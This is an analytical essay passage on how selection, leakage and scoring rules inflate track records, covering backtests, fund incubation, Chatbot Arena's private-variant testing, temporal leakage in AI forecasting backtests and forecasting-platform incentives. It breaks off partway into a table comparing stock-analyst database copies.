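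Besides selection, the drop could also have come from changes in the markets or from too many people using the same strategy. But the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Overfitting would explain this, since a strategy with more settings gives its designer more versions to try. The strategies probably weren't all worthless, because about half would then have had negative live ratios, and only 30% did. Bailey and colleagues had already written that impressive backtests typically combine a valid insight with some overfitting.

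They also made the stronger claim that a good overfitted backtest predicts losses. This happened in their simulations when gains in one period tended to reverse in the next, so the search favoured strategies that were likely to lose next. The two studies give this claim little support. Most of the banks' strategies still earned more than a safe asset, and a strong relationship in either direction would have produced a much higher $R^2$ on Quantopian.

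### Funds that open to the public after they succeed

Selection can distort records made with real money too. In fund incubation, an investment company starts several small funds privately, waits a few years, and opens the successful ones to the public. Those funds keep their early records, while the others close and most investors never hear of them.

Suppose a company incubates ten funds whose managers have no skill, and each fund's annual return differs from the market's with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Over three years, the standard error of a fund's average return is $6/\sqrt{3} = 3.5$ points. The best of the ten should beat the market by about $1.57 \times 3.5 = 5.4$ points a year, and the company can truthfully advertise that record. The company had money at stake in all ten funds, so staking money on every attempt doesn't prevent selective disclosure.

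Backfilling causes a similar problem in hedge fund databases, because funds choose whether to report their returns. A manager may wait for a good run before joining a database, then supply the returns from earlier years. Funds that failed early never join, so the average fund in the database seems to have had an excellent start. An analyst who wants a fairer average has to drop each fund's returns from before it joined.

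Many mutual fund companies also close or replace funds that perform badly. Bailey and colleagues accept that the motive may be innocent, but say the effect is the same as hiding experiments.

### Meta's 27 private models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores, such that a model with score $R_i$ should beat one with score $R_j$ with probability

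$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of contests, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. A model's score is therefore a forecast of how often people will prefer its answers to those of other models.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies tested many unreleased models on the site under false names and published a score only for the one they released. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they started the study because they thought the site showed visitors one of Cohere's models too rarely.

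To find the private models, the researchers used a script to collect 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, asking the models who they were and who had trained them. Responses from "kronus", "polus" and "rhea", among others, identified them as Llama, trained by Meta. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard in the month before Meta released Llama 4. The separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories.

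A model's description of itself is imperfect evidence. Some of the site's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, so the authors had to use the systems' names to identify them. But in their published reply, the site's operators did not dispute the count of Meta models. It is less clear whether all 27 were candidates for the same place on the leaderboard, since Meta released more than one Llama 4 model.

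According to the abstract of the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the company that tested 27 variants then made one model public, in second place on the leaderboard. This model was a version of Llama 4 Maverick, but not the one Meta released for people to use. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted the leaderboard operators' statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operators added the released version to the site and promised to change their rules. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks.

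### How much is the choice of 27 worth?

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulating a provider whose models average 1,200 points. In the main text of their paper, the best of 20 variants scores about 50 points above that average, but a summary box still lists a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, apparently left over from an earlier version. Both figures depend on how much the variants differ, which the researchers had to assume because they could not see the private models' scores.

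If the variants are identical, only luck separates them. A score based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 27 should therefore score about $2.03 \times 6.3 = 13$ points too high. (The authors' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses an upper limit as if it were the expected value. The formula above gives 14.)

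When the variants' true scores differ, the best measured score is further above the average, but less of that lead is due to luck. If the true scores and the measurement errors both follow normal curves, luck accounts for a fraction $\sigma_e^2/(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)$ of the expected lead, where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $\sigma_e$ is the standard error.

| Standard deviation of the 27 variants' true scores | Expected lead of the best score over the average | Real difference | Luck |
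|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 | 43 | 39 | 4 |

This helps explain why the two sides disagreed so much about the size of the gain. The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argued that the simulation confused picking a better model with picking a lucky score, and that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is largely right for someone deciding which model to use, because only the last column would mislead them. But the whole lead could mislead someone who wants to know which company is better at building models. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models and showed that the weaker family can rank higher if its maker picks the best of several variants while its rival submits only one.

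Even a real difference in score between models is only a difference in winning votes on Arena, which may not reflect quality elsewhere. Researchers trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of contests against a small Llama model on a set of 500 Arena prompts. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators objected that an AI judge, not human voters, decided these contests, so the result may not carry over to the leaderboard. A company that tests more variants also receives more Arena prompts, so private testing may help it both by letting it choose its best variant and by giving it more data to train on.

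The researchers also tried the strategy on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap, but the experiment still showed that a provider could submit the same model twice and keep the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and that gap probably reflects some real difference as well as luck.

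### The operators' reply and the rules in 2026

The leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that 50 private tests would raise a score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points that the formula gives for identical variants. They added that the advantage shrinks toward zero as new people vote, which is true but may take a while. If the site pools old and new votes, a 13-point advantage from luck after 3,000 votes would fall to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1.3 after 27,000 new votes.

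They also denied favouring large companies. They said they had published their policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for. By their count, Cohere itself had tested nine since January 2025. Singh and colleagues replied, in effect, that few providers knew this was possible, since they themselves had learned of it only after asking why one of their own models appeared so rarely. No academic laboratories took part in the private tests, which fits that account, but those laboratories may simply have had fewer models to test.

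In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) was disappointed that the Arena's operators did not address the cherry-picking in their first statements. The operators had pointed out that the site publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This stops a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody can use, but the company can still look at all the scores before deciding which model to release.

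The operators promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it collected another 2,000 votes. Under the rules in force in April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site marks the score of any model that it tested privately before release as "preliminary", however many variants the company tried. The rules require "enough" new votes to remove the label but don't give a number.

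Arena's rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A company that wants a leaderboard score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Companies may still test several variants privately, and Arena gives them the results in private. They can withdraw an unreleased model mid-test, but nobody can stop the test of a public one. An undated and apparently later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps all of these provisions. Neither version requires anyone to disclose how many variants a company tried. Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) had proposed publishing every attempt and limiting each company to about three private models at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal.

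### Why readers need the trial count

The new votes that Arena collects after a release are a good remedy for luck, because the company did not use them to choose the model. Investors can similarly wait for live results. If they can't wait, they have to discount the result they have by an amount that depends on how many strategies the researcher tried. A Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years is strong evidence of merit if the researcher tried only one strategy, but the best of 1,000 worthless strategies would show about the same ratio.

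Dishonest researchers can hide how many attempts they made, but honest ones often leave the number out too. Bailey and colleagues think that analysts and fund managers probably believe in their backtests, and that hedge fund managers often don't realise that most of the backtests they receive may be useless. Attempts are also hard to count, since a researcher may abandon an idea after a glance at a chart, and near-copies of a strategy shouldn't count as separate attempts. Public registers of trials can help, and safety tests of AI need the count as well. Even a rough count would be useful, because the discount for luck grows slowly once the number of attempts is large. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 raises the expected luck in the best result only from 2.5 standard errors to 3.3, whereas going from one to ten raises it from zero to 1.6.

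Willison asked for a footnote beside the top-ranked model that would state how many variants its maker had tested and how the others scored. Readers could use the number of variants to estimate how much of the top score might be luck. The other scores would show whether the company had built a strong family of models or a single model that happened to do well.

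## Can tests on past events show how well an AI forecasts?

Tests on past events, or backtests, can show how well an AI forecasts only if the AI has no way of finding out what happened, which is hard to arrange. A backtest can overstate an AI's skill even if its developer runs it once and reports the result honestly.

Developers use backtests, which test a model on past events, because live questions take too long to resolve. To score a language model's forecast of next year's inflation, they have to wait a year, and by then they may have replaced the model. A backtest gives them a score immediately, but they have to limit the model to what people knew on some past date. The risk is temporal leakage, in which the forecaster gets information from after the supposed forecast date. Paleka and colleagues found that this information can enter through the model's training data, its search results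 and the choice of questions.

### How the future gets in

Most developers state a training cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge supposedly stops. A model may have memorised the outcomes of earlier events, so testers prefer questions that resolved after the cutoff. But developers publish cutoffs to warn users about out-of-date answers, and the dates are not exact enough to guarantee that the outcomes were absent from the training data. Some cutoffs cover only the main phase of training, and later training on users' feedback can add newer information.

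Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This doesn't prove that its training data covered the meeting, because newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit and the model could have guessed the day. Testing a model on events after its release is safer than relying on its stated cutoff, since most developers don't alter a model after releasing it. Even then, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot can contain news. Those for Anthropic's Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

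Many forecasting systems also search the web, and testers try to limit the results to pages from before the forecast date. Search engines often get these dates wrong, because site owners update old pages and add new comments and sidebars. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, among pages from January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize that the group won in October.

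Correctly dated pages can leak information too, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Testers can filter out pages that openly mention later events, but that doesn't correct the ranking. A simpler search engine that only matches words would avoid the problem, though its results would probably be less useful.

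The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no memory of the events and no access to the web. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester included the question in a 2025 backtest of resolved questions. A model that knows the test date can work out that the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Paleka and colleagues found that such questions made up at least 3.8% of a test set that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024 and at least 10% of one that Tao and colleagues used in 2025. A model that scores a perfect 0 on these questions and 0.20 on the rest would have an average Brier score of 0.192 on the first set and 0.180 on the second. Every model can benefit from this, so it may not change how models rank against each other. It matters more when testers compare models with people who forecast the same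 questions live and had no such clue. Testers can avoid the problem by using only questions for which they could have confirmed either answer by the day of the test.

Questions that developers generate from old news articles have a similar problem, since news is mostly about things that happened. On the yes-or-no questions that Dai and colleagues made this way, even weak classifiers got over 80% right by using shortcuts in the questions. Paleka and colleagues estimated, in what they called a subjective judgement, that over 90% of that set was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, such as a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

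### Why the usual check for leakage fails

Testers usually check whether a model has memorised answers by comparing its scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. They suspect memorisation if the model did much better on the earlier questions.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so leakage was impossible. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and measured how much its Brier score improved on a human crowd's in each half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the check would have wrongly flagged them. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions. When Zhang and Stadie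 limited all five models to that span, March to July 2026, the gaps fell to 0.017 or less and none was significant.

The likely explanation is that a model's legitimate knowledge becomes outdated. A model trained on text up to December has a better basis for forecasting events in January than in June, as would a person who stopped reading the news in December. Leakage and recent knowledge both improve scores on older questions, and both depend on the model's training cutoff.

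Scores alone can't separate the effect of leakage from that of fresher knowledge. Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.17 on later ones. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.17 on both sets, which would mean leakage improved its earlier score by 0.05. Its fresher knowledge might instead explain the whole difference, which would mean leakage had no effect. Or the earlier questions might have been harder, so that the model would have scored 0.25 on them without leakage, which would mean leakage improved its score by 0.13. All three explanations fit the scores, and would still fit if the tester added thousands of questions.

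Zhang and Stadie prove this under the weak assumptions that leakage doesn't worsen the average score and that it stops at the cutoff. The amount removed could then be anything from zero to one minus the measured score, which is 0.88 here. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to gain from it. Let $h$ be the probability the model would have given honestly, and let $o$ be the outcome, 1 or 0. Suppose leaked information pulls the forecast a fraction $w$ of the way toward the outcome, so that the model states

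$$p = (1-w)h + wo.$$

Subtracting $o$ from both sides shows that the error shrinks by the factor $1-w$:

$$p - o = (1-w)(h-o).$$

The Brier score squares the error, so it shrinks to $(1-w)^2(h-o)^2$. The amount removed is

$$(h-o)^2 - (1-w)^2(h-o)^2 = w(2-w)(h-o)^2.$$

Leakage therefore removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the honest Brier score.

| Pull toward the outcome, $w$ | Share of the honest Brier score removed |
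|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

For example, a model might forecast 70% instead of 40% because it partly remembers that an event happened. Its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. If its forecast without the memory had been 90%, the same partial memory would have raised it to 95% and improved the score by only 0.0075. Leakage improves scores most on questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong, so the average contamination rate is a poor measure of how much leakage distorted the result.

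Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by contaminating a model on purpose. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same ordinary text mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The documents stated the outcomes for only one copy, so both copies learned about recent events but only one learned the answers. The number of documents per question varied at random from zero to 64. The contaminated copy's Brier score was better than the other's by about 0.01 on questions with one document, about 0.04 on those with 16 and 0.063 on those with 64. It had no advantage on questions with no documents.

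To check the formula, they estimated $w$ from how far the contaminated copy's probabilities had moved, then predicted the improvement for five groups of questions, from easy to hard, at two levels of contamination. Seven of the ten predictions fell within the margin of error. The formula was furthest off on the hardest questions, where it predicted too much improvement because the contaminated copy made less use of what it had read. Even so, with 64 documents, the improvement was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth.

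### Two ways to measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie conclude that a tester needs information from outside the backtest, and they propose two sources.

A known training cutoff gives one way to measure leakage. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as questions get further from the cutoff, but memorised outcomes stop there. If the model's error jumps at that date, the jump measures leakage on questions just before it. The model may have seen little text about the last few weeks before its cutoff, which would make the jump smaller, so a small jump doesn't rule out more leakage on earlier questions.

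Evaluators can also estimate leakage with a control model that has not seen the outcomes but whose legitimate knowledge fades at the same rate as the tested model's. If the tested model scores 0.05 better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, and the control scores 0.04 better, the estimated leakage is 0.01, because the control's change comes from recent knowledge alone. The two models don't have to be equally good, but a control that is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge makes an uncontaminated model look contaminated. In one case, replacing a carefully matched control with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the leakage estimate to 0.055.

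Their deliberately contaminated model also showed that a jump in error can overstate the effect of leakage. The error jumped by 0.052 at the cutoff, but leakage had improved scores by only 0.024 on average. The two figures differ partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean toward "no". This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff but made later ones worse.

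Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among the commercial models they tested. When they compared GPT-5.5's backtested forecasts with live forecasts from two related models, its advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 questions came from before that date, and the drop was smaller and could easily be chance when they compared GPT-5.5 with other companies' models. Five other models looked suspicious on the usual check but showed no significant leakage when compared with a matched control. However, these tests could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more, so they would probably have missed the 0.024 in the deliberately contaminated model. Zhang and Stadie recommend live tests when developers have time to wait.

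### Live tests against professional forecasters

In a live test, models answer questions before anyone knows the answers, so they can't have memorised them. Some live tests are quick, but those can cover only events in the near future. For *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament, and posted the paper the day after the final.

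Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run the longest series of live comparisons between AI systems and expert forecasters. In its spring 2026 tournament, AI bots answered 297 scored questions, on subjects from petrol prices to elections. Metaculus released the questions one at a time and gave the bots 90 minutes for each. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question, with the same deadline as the bots, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

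Metaculus combined the ten professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots. It chose the ten from 173 bots by their scores on the questions that the professionals didn't answer, so that luck in the selection wouldn't inflate the team's result. The head-to-head score on each question is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bot team's probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right).$$

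If the bots say 60%, the professionals say 66%, and the event happens, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
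| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave about 18% less probability than the professionals to what actually happened. That gap was far too large to be luck (p = 0.00001, according to Metaculus). By summer 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much 93.5% of the time. This p-value also implies a standard error of about three points, which is the basis for the interval in the last row. Either the professionals or the bots could still be several points better.

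Better models probably explain much of the improvement. In a survey after the spring tournament, the ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied had all used GPT-5.2 or later. The software around the models improved too. Metaculus's own simple bots, which run one prompt on a standard model, used to reach the top ten, but none did in spring 2026.

The professionals nearly tied with a selected team of bots. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The top four on a leaderboard of individuals were all professionals, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Bots have also done well against the wider public. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in Metaculus's open summer competition. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year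 earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

### ForecastBench and its human baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. AI systems submit their forecasts before the outcomes are known, and a system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

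In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

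In this comparison, AI systems continue to forecast future events, but the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions. It adjusts the scores for how hard each set of questions was, and acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable over time. If it overestimates how hard recent questions were, current AI systems get too much credit. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

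Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, raised this problem in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It also pointed out that AI developers can make several attempts and benefit from the luckiest. In *Not So Fast*, it argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions.

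Its most serious objection is that an AI may copy market prices. It cited the institute's own earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. A copied forecast can still be accurate, and someone who only wants a good probability may not mind, but copying doesn't show that the AI can forecast questions that no market covers. Metaculus's test is stronger on this point because its bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, and both teams answered the same questions at about the same time.

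### Were the earlier claims of parity wrong?

Paleka and colleagues name three papers from 2024 that suggested language models could already rival human forecasters. Two relied on backtests, and the third tested models live on only 31 questions. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that leakage or other flaws inflated the results. The papers also mostly compared the models with crowds, which may be easier to match than a team of selected professionals.

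Metaculus's results still suggest that the claims were premature, at least as claims about the best human forecasters. Its professionals clearly beat the bots in the third quarter of 2024, and their lead was even larger in the second quarter of 2025. The claims of parity in 2026 have much better support, because they rest on live tests, in which models forecast events that haven't happened yet and so can't remember the outcomes. But Metaculus's questions resolve within months, so its results can't show whether AI systems would match professionals at forecasting events five years away.

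## How do timing and later changes improve a record?

Forecasters can improve their records without forecasting better by choosing when and what to forecast, or by changing old forecasts. Forecasting sites have addressed some of these problems through their scoring rules, but one widely used rule created a new problem. The best evidence on changed records comes from finance, where researchers kept old copies of databases and compared them with newer ones.

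### Joining late

Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and resolves yes. Ruth says 50% for the first 90 days and 95% for the last ten. Sam makes no forecast until the last ten days, when he also says 95%. If a site averages each person's daily Brier scores over the days when they had a forecast, Ruth scores

$$0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.1 \times 0.0025 = 0.225,$$

and Sam scores 0.0025. His score is 90 times better, although they gave identical forecasts on every day when both were forecasting. Ruth told people from the start that the event was as likely as not. Sam told them nothing until day 91.

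The profile pages on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, have this weakness. According to the site's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the large Brier score at the top of a profile leaves out the days before a person's first forecast on each question. The leaderboards instead use a relative Brier score, which subtracts the crowd's median score on the same days. This removes Sam's advantage, because if most people were also saying 95% by day 91, his relative score is zero.

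Timing would matter even less on a site that counted only the last forecast before resolution. Ruth and Sam would both score 0.0025, as would someone who had said 95% since the first day. But early accuracy is more useful to people who have to plan. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* gives the example of a forecast that misses an industry's annual sales by 1%, which is a better forecast a year before the figures come out than five days before.

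### Choosing easy questions

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined the incentives on Good Judgment Open, Metaculus and CSET-Foretell, a site run by a Georgetown University research centre. They began with the choice of questions, which affects even a perfect forecaster's score. Such a forecaster expects a Brier score of $q(1-q)$ on an event with probability $q$, which is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.0475 for a 5% chance.

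A forecaster with an average score of 0.16 should therefore skip every question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the exact probability, since $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Any forecast between 40% and 60% makes that average worse whatever happens, because it misses by more than 0.4 and so scores above $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd changes which questions are worth skipping. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster is certain that the event won't happen, a forecast of 0% beats the crowd's score by only $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by more than 0.05, so answering would reduce their average lead. CSET-Foretell avoided this by adding up relative scores instead of averaging them, so even a small gain helped.

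Adding up scores can reward people for copying the crowd on as many questions as possible. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average of 40%. If the event happens, the copier scores 0.36, where lower is better, while the other two average 0.40. If it doesn't, the copier scores 0.16 and the others average 0.20. The copier gains 0.04 either way without knowing anything about the question. Good Judgment Open prevents this by subtracting the crowd's median score, so someone who copies the median forecast gets a relative score of zero. Metaculus's points system in 2021 also rewarded volume. One top-50 forecaster on the site thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median.

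### Counting successes before failures

A prediction that something will happen by a deadline can come true at any time before then, but it can fail only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster predicts that each of 20 breakthroughs will happen within ten years, and ten of them do, one each year. After three years, three predictions have come true and none has failed, so the forecaster seems to be right three times out of three, even though the final record will be ten out of 20.

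At least one forecaster has openly taken advantage of the delay. A CSET-Foretell question asked whether the US government would file an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the site's top 1%, who noted that a "yes" would earn a lot of points while a "no" could not resolve for years, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". A site may also close before its questions resolve. CSET-Foretell later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since shut down. Its archive lists 409 published questions, only 298 of which were scored.

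Questions that ask when something will happen have a similar bias, because events that happen early resolve first. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* found that seven of 41 such questions about AI had resolved, six of them early. That could happen even if forecasters had not underestimated the pace of AI. If all 41 forecast dates were still several years away, every event that had happened so far would be early, even if half of the 41 eventually turned out to be late.

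Readers can allow for this more easily if they know how many predictions are still open. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reported that its staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and received a score, so readers could see that most were still unscored.

A prediction without a firm deadline, such as "within a few years", may never count as a failure because the deadline can always be read as later. Even a stated window can end later if people keep repeating it unchanged, as happened with Suleyman's. Extending a deadline can also be reasonable. Good Judgment Open pushes back the closing date of some questions that never specified a deadline, for example when parties take longer than expected to choose a prime minister.

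### Why Good Judgment Open's rule was not proper

Good Judgment Open multiplies each relative Brier score by the participation rate, which is the percentage of days the question was open on which the person had a forecast. This can reward people for forecasting early, but Sempere and Lawsen proved that the rule is not proper, because of how it treats questions that end early. If a question due to last a year resolves after two weeks, someone who forecast for those two weeks gets a participation rate of 100%, so their forecasts count as much as a full year's would have.

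In their main example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks. Otherwise it will resolve no after 52 weeks. A forecaster says $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% from then on. Leaving out the crowd's score, which the forecaster can't control, the expected score is

$$0.1(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}\,p^2.$$

The $\tfrac{2}{52}$ appears only in the second term. If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score, but if it doesn't, 50 perfect weeks dilute them. The forecaster gets the best expected score at

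$$p = \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{52}} \approx 0.74.$$

Someone who believes 10% should therefore say 74%, which lowers the expected score from 0.081 to 0.026. The incentive gets stronger as the early period gets shorter. With a 1% chance that a two-year question resolves yes on its first day, the best forecast is about 88%. (The paper says 99.86%, apparently because its authors entered 1% as 1.)

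Dividing by the question's full scheduled length, even if it ends early, fixes this. Both terms then contain $\tfrac{2}{52}$, and the best forecast is the honest 10%.

The flaw's effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen give one example, a question on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021. The crowd's probability started too high and then fell. This fits the incentive, but people may simply have overestimated the chance. Sempere and Lawsen doubted that anyone was exploiting the rule on purpose. Forecasters could have learned the habit from their scores, or those who already had it could have risen up the leaderboard.

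The flaw may matter beyond the site itself, because Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of its users. It could also account for some of the apparent benefit of extremizing, the practice of moving a crowd's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, which helped Good Judgment's researchers win a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and that if it won't happen, this will become clear halfway through the question. Under the improper rule, where lower scores are better, saying 75% in the first half gives an expected score of 0.150, against 0.168 for the honest 60%. But Good Judgment reported that its superforecasters were 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team, and a 10% to 20% advantage from the rule would not explain that. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the effect was small.

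Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. The company also said that the private platform its superforecasters use has a proper scoring rule.

### What the platforms have changed since

Metaculus already handled early resolution correctly in 2021 but has since replaced its points system. Its *Scores FAQ* describes two scores introduced in late 2023, both based on the logarithmic score. The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the question, and the Baseline score compares them with a forecast of 50%. Metaculus averages both over the question's full scheduled duration, counting zero for the time before a person's first forecast and for any time left after an early resolution.

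On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who gives probability $p$ to the correct answer has a Baseline score of $100(1 + \log_2 p)$, so a 95% forecast scores 92.6 and a 50% forecast scores 0. Ruth and Sam would each score 9.3, because each said 95% for a tenth of the time. Someone who said 95% for all 100 days would score 92.6. Sam no longer beats Ruth, and he misses most of the credit he would have received if he had forecast early.

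Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero. It awards prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. This gives skilled forecasters a reason to answer early and often, though people who expect to do worse than the crowd still lose nothing by skipping a question. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first on many tournament questions to discourage copying. It can also calculate a "spot" score, which counts only each person's forecast at one set time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus uses spot scores to compare AI bots with professionals.

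Good Judgment Open seems to have kept the flawed rule. Its June 2024 explanation still describes multiplying scores by the participation rate and mentions no correction for questions that end early.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the successor to CSET-Foretell, also kept relative Brier scores. By September 2024, its *Frequently Asked Questions* said forecasters could "quit" a question and receive no scores for later days. Quitting limits the damage from a forecast that is going badly, but it doesn't erase the scores from earlier days. A forecaster could get much the same protection by copying the crowd.

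### Updating a forecast and overwriting it

Good forecasters change their minds when they get new evidence. To do this honestly, they add a new forecast and leave the old one visible with its date. If they overwrite the old forecast, later readers see only the new one. If Ruth could replace her 50% with 95% for the whole 100 days, her average score would fall from 0.225 to 0.0025. She would look as accurate as Sam and also seem to have known the answer three months before he did.

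The same distinction applies to people who change their predicted date for advanced AI or how they grade their old predictions. A reader who can see both versions can judge whether the change was reasonable. Good Judgment Open doesn't let anyone delete a forecast, because people might do so once they saw they were going to score badly.

It is hard to tell from a current record whether someone has overwritten it. An outsider usually needs an older copy.

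### Rewriting the records of stock analysts

Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston (2009), in *Rewriting History*, compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a database of stock recommendations that researchers and investors use to judge analysts. Each copy, downloaded between 2000 and 2007, contained the database's whole history of US recommendations up to that point. Each record gives the broker, the stock, the date, usually the analyst's name, and a rating from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). For the period that two consecutive downloads both covered, the records should have been identical, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of them had changed.

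| Downloads compared | Records in earlier download | Ratings altered | Records deleted | Records added | Names removed | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
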